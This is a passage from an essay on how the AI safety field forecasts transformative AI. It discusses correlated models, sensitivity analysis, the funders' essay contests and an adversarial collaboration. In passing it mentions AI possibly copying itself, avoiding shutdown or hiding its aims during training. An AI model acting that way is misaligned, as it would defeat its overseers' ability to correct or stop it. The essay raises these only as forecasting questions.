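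The Hub's combined forecasts were least reliable when the epidemic changed direction. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averaging the models could not remove this error because most of them shared it. Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they looked. Errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one week, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times as large as at one week.

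The results were worse for cases, which rise before deaths do. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that during the growth phases of three waves, the 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the number of cases fell outside the combined forecast's 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

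AI safety has combined people's opinions, on Metaculus and in the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, but it seems to have no hub that collects models. This is partly because it has few models to collect, and partly because nobody can score them quickly without a regular record of outcomes, which forecasters of transformative AI lack. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) could weight 22 models by their performance because new death figures arrived every week.

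### Counting models that share assumptions

Ten models that agree look like strong evidence, but they may be worth fewer than two. Suppose that n models have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average, which measures how far it tends to be from the truth, is then (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times the variance of a single model. For fully independent models it would be 1 ÷ n. The number of independent models that would do equally well is therefore

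effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten models with a correlation of 0.6, this is 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. Adding 90 more models of the same kind raises it only to 1.66, and no number of them can raise it above 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would help far more, raising the figure for the original ten to 3.6.

Climate scientists have had to deal with this problem because their models are related. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) explains that research centres share some model components or code them in similar ways. This affects a method in which scientists look across many models for a link between something observable today, such as the behaviour of clouds, and future warming. The link might be real, or it might exist only because several models contain the same code. Scientists can check whether it holds in the next generation of models,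 but that is a weak test if the centres have kept much of their old code.

Cloud modelling is a partly encouraging case. Many centres were writing new cloud code, so the newer models had less in common with the old ones. But scientists suspect that the models still lack some important cloud processes, which remain hard to represent accurately. Two teams can write entirely separate programs and still make the same mistake if neither knows about a missing process.

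The shared parts are easier to see in AI forecasting. For example, Cotra's and Davidson's models share a slow rate of algorithmic progress, and the AI Futures Model and its simplified version both use METR's time horizons.

Funders' estimates also shared sources. In September 2022 the Future Fund, then a large funder independent of Open Philanthropy, gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. Nick Beckstead, who made the estimate, cited Carlsmith's report on the brain and Davidson's semi-informative priors, and said that his view of the compute requirement was similar to Cotra's. He relied on Carlsmith again for the risk of catastrophe. He acknowledged how much he cited Open Philanthropy's reports, and said he did so because they were very good and he knew them well. He also used his own judgement, so his estimate was somewhat useful as a check, but much less so than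 one by somebody who had started from different sources.

Nobody can calculate r for forecasts of transformative AI, because that requires a history of errors and none of the main forecasts has come due. Models that share a well-measured input, such as chip prices, are unlikely to go wrong together because of it. A shared guess is more harmful, and the rate of algorithmic progress was close to a guess in 2020.

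### Varying every input

Sensitivity analysis identifies the guesses that affect a model's answer most. The modeller gives every input a plausible range and reruns the model across those ranges. One person can do this with a spreadsheet, or even by hand for the one-line version of Bio Anchors, starting from 10²³ operations for the largest training run in 2020.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Requirement of 10³¹ | Requirement of 10³⁵ | Requirement of 10³⁸ |
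|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2047 | 2060 | 2070 |
| 3.6-fold | 2034 | 2042 | 2047 |
| 10-fold | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |

Starting from the middle of the table, changing the requirement moves the date within a 13-year range, and changing the growth rate moves it within a 28-year range. Changing both inputs together is also important, because a high requirement adds many more years when growth is slow. Changing one at a time gives dates from 2032 to 2060, while changing both gives dates from 2028 to 2070.

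The method can identify an important input without revealing its true value. Suppose a modeller had kept the other inputs at their central values and tried every rate of algorithmic progress in the studies that Cotra drew on. The earliest forecast would have been 2037, compared with about 2032 using Epoch AI's later figures.

Researchers can't vary an input that the model lacks, so Davidson had to build a different one to study how AI might speed up AI research.

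AI safety researchers have made only partial use of sensitivity analysis. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her main forecast used single values for the growth rates. Kokotajlo's median of about 2030 is a useful second forecast from the same model, but it reflects one person's opinions about the inputs. Finding out which inputs deserve more research requires varying them systematically, including those nobody disputes.

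### Paying people to disagree

A funder can pay critics to look for problems outside its model. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about AI, because it suspected that its assumptions had received too little scrutiny. It published its estimates and the changes to them that would win $500,000. It defined AGI as AI that transforms the economy about as much as cheap programs able to do any human job would.

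| Claim | Fund's estimate | Moving it to either of these wins $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) |
| Humanity loses control and suffers an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |

The fund offered $1.5 million for arguments that moved either the 2043 or the catastrophe estimate below 3% or above 75%. Critics who argued for later dates or lower risk had a somewhat easier task, because smaller shifts in that direction required weaker evidence. Moving someone from 20% to 10% takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, whereas moving them from 20% to 45% takes evidence that favors the claim by a factor of about 3.3.

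The fund also arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries and recommend prizes that the staff had missed. This was a sensible safeguard in case the fund did not want to admit it had wasted tens of millions of dollars. But the panel was probably poorly suited to catching neglected arguments for early AI, since the superforecasters in that year's tournament expected AI much later than the experts did.

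None of this got a proper test, because the fund's parent company, FTX, went bankrupt before the deadline and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 for six essays. It asked how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous members of its staff. Their own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Two thirds of the marks were for changing the judges' beliefs and one third for clarifying concepts. The contest drew 135 entries, and Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named these winners:

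| Prize | Winner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI is unlikely to hide its aims during training by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Starting estimates of catastrophe, drawn from comparable cases |
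| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitation is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | How uncertainty about each step affects estimates of AI risk |

Open Philanthropy called the 2022 tournament the best recent challenge to its views and gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for it. The tournament's superforecasters had also forecast later dates and lower risks.

### Did only one kind of critic win?

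In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that all the prize money went to arguments for later dates and lower risk, and he was essentially right about the result. In the comments on the announcement, Schukraft agreed that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was. Hobbhahn's essay arguing for earlier dates won nothing.

How strongly the results suggest bias depends on the mix of strong entries the judges had to choose from. If half had argued for earlier dates or higher risk, fair judges would have picked six sceptical winners only about 1.6% of the time. If nine out of ten had been sceptical, fair judges would have done so 53% of the time. Open Philanthropy did not publish that breakdown with the results, so readers can't tell from the winners alone whether the judges were biased.

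Schukraft's explanation was that the judges wanted the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views, so sceptical winners were unsurprising. But an essay showing that AI was coming sooner, or was more dangerous, than Open Philanthropy thought would also have been a challenge. If the judges took "challenge" to mean scepticism, Yudkowsky had identified a fault. They may have made that mistake without noticing, because Open Philanthropy already took AI much more seriously than most institutions did, and most of the critics its staff met probably thought it took AI too seriously.

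The philosopher David Thorstad had objected earlier that the contest needed outside judges. The organiser replied that outsiders would find it harder to represent the views the contest was supposed to change. This is a fair point if the aim is to inform one organisation, but it also means that the winning essays were those the staff found persuasive or useful, which is weaker evidence that the arguments were good.

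Several readers thought some of the winning arguments were weak. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets and stood by nearly all of it. When the essay won, he regretted not having thought to enter his rebuttal in the contest. Another commenter thought it was already obvious that markets did not expect AGI soon. Matthew Barnett replied that even obvious claims deserve a precise test, but he doubted the essay's assumption that expectations of transformative AI would reliably raise interest rates.

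Bates's essay combined different people's estimates for each step on the way to a catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI, objected that it treated the answers at different steps as independent. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers freely gives four combinations, two of which are 90% × 10%, and the average falls to 25%. Estimates for different steps can be correlated, just as models can, because a pessimist about one step is often a pessimist about the next. Ignoring this can make the overall risk look much lower.

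Schukraft said that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views "a ton". Including the separate award, the contest cost only $300,000, less than 1% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. A better version would offer separate prizes for arguments in each direction, accept rebuttals of other entries, and publish the judges' estimates before and after they read the winners.

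### Putting opponents together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and to agree on evidence that could change their minds, whereas essay writers rarely have to answer the people they disagree with. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023.

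The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

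| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

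The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

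Another of the institute's examples shows that a question can matter a great deal to both sides without being likely to bring them together. Two people agree that an event has a 20% chance of happening, but they disagree about how likely a second outcome is. The first person puts that outcome at 25%, and would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it did not. The second puts it at 1%, and would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. The gap between them would shrink to about 3 points if the event happened and grow to about 29 if it did not, so the expected gap is 24 points, the same as at the start. A question can usually be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about its answer as well as care about it.

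The groups' deeper differences were about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, so they disagreed more about timing than about whether such outcomes would occur. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often harmed others. No measurement due by 2030 is likely to settle this disagreement about starting assumptions.

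Scientists in other fields change their minds somewhat more often. In a survey of people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported some change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many had at least learned when each theory held. Unlike the AI participants, though, they could usually run an experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report from a collaboration on theories of consciousness, warns that even tests on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. The AI participants had a similar problem, because the questions they could answer by 2030 were often far from what they disagreed about.

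The collaboration did show much more clearly where the two sides disagreed, and there may now be an easier way to do this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare what proponents and critics of AI had said on a popular podcast. Like the institute, it found that they differed mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect, and less in their moral values. This kind of analysis helps outsiders, but the participants in 2023 hardly changed their views even though they understood each other.

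The institute also found that one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It thought people would probably treat such a change as a sign of new evidence. But where many people already defer to the same few forecasters, following peers in this way could also spread an error.

### Plans that work for several dates

If people won't agree on a date, they can look for actions that do reasonably well whichever date is right. A planner lists several possible timelines and scores each plan under each one. A plan's regret under a timeline is the difference between its score and the score of the best plan for that timeline. A cautious planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In the table below, which uses invented scores, a funder can pay for experiments on current systems, a programme to train researchers, or half of each.

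| Plan | AI in 5 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 30 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Training | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Half of each | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |

The mixed plan is never the best choice, but it is the safest by this rule. How much benefit it gives up depends on how much the funder knows. If the three dates have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, training has an expected score of 6.8, the mixed plan 5.2 and experiments 3.6. If the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%, experiments score 6.8, the mixed plan 5.1 and training 3.4. In either case the mixed plan gives up about a quarter of the possible benefit, while a funder who trusts the wrong forecast gives up about half.

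Open Philanthropy came close to this approach when Karnofsky planned for AI arriving in three, five or ten years. The former Berkeley researcher also thought people should look for actions that would be useful whenever AI arrives. He added that this sometimes means giving up a lot of value, and that people should then use their best forecast.

Some long projects are worth choosing even though transformative AI might arrive before they finish. Suppose a project takes five years to produce anything, and there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes it useless. The project keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still worth choosing if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative.

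Robustness can also reduce the attention a work receives. In the discussion of Open Philanthropy's record, Yudkowsky criticised the title *AI 2027* for sacrificing future credibility to short-term gains. Kokotajlo said that he and his colleagues would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had objected before publication, and that in hindsight *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. Others thought that a title without a year would have drawn fewer readers. *AI 2027* reached the US Vice President, which it might not have done under a safer title that would still make sense in 2035.

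There is much less evidence for robust planning than for combining forecasts, because a funder experiences only one future and never learns how its other plans would have done. Robust planning also protects only against possibilities the planner has considered. A funder who takes every date for transformative AI from versions of Bio Anchors may prepare for its arrival in 2035, 2050 or 2070, but not in 2028.

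### What a small field can use

Few people can build a detailed model of AI progress, and one such report took Open Philanthropy more than a year, according to the former Berkeley researcher. A hub with 90 teams therefore isn't feasible. Sensitivity analysis is the obvious first step, because a model's builders can do it in days and it shows which inputs are worth measuring again.

A smaller hub could still work if it collected forecasts of those inputs instead of the date of transformative AI. Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency, hardware prices and spending within a year or two. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a forecast of 1.3-fold is off by a factor of 2.3 after one year and by more than five after two. Someone would have to pay for regular measurements, but the field would no longer have to wait for transformative AI to learn whose assumptions were failing.

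A second team that starts from scratch is probably the best use of a limited budget for estimating the date itself. By the formula for correlated models, two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth at least as much as any number of models with a correlation of 0.6. Such a team would be hard to find within AI safety, where most people with the right skills have probably read Cotra's report. It would be easier to find among economists or statisticians who haven't read it, and they should write down their method before they see hers.

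A single main funder makes every kind of criticism less independent. Open Philanthropy judged its own contest and paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the participants who were concerned about AI risk. This does not make the results wrong, and the sceptics felt free to disagree. But a funder that wants to find its blind spots should let somebody else choose the critics and judges, as the Future Fund partly planned. It should also use robust planning for grants that cannot wait, since a second model may take a year to build and the quickest useful measurements take months.
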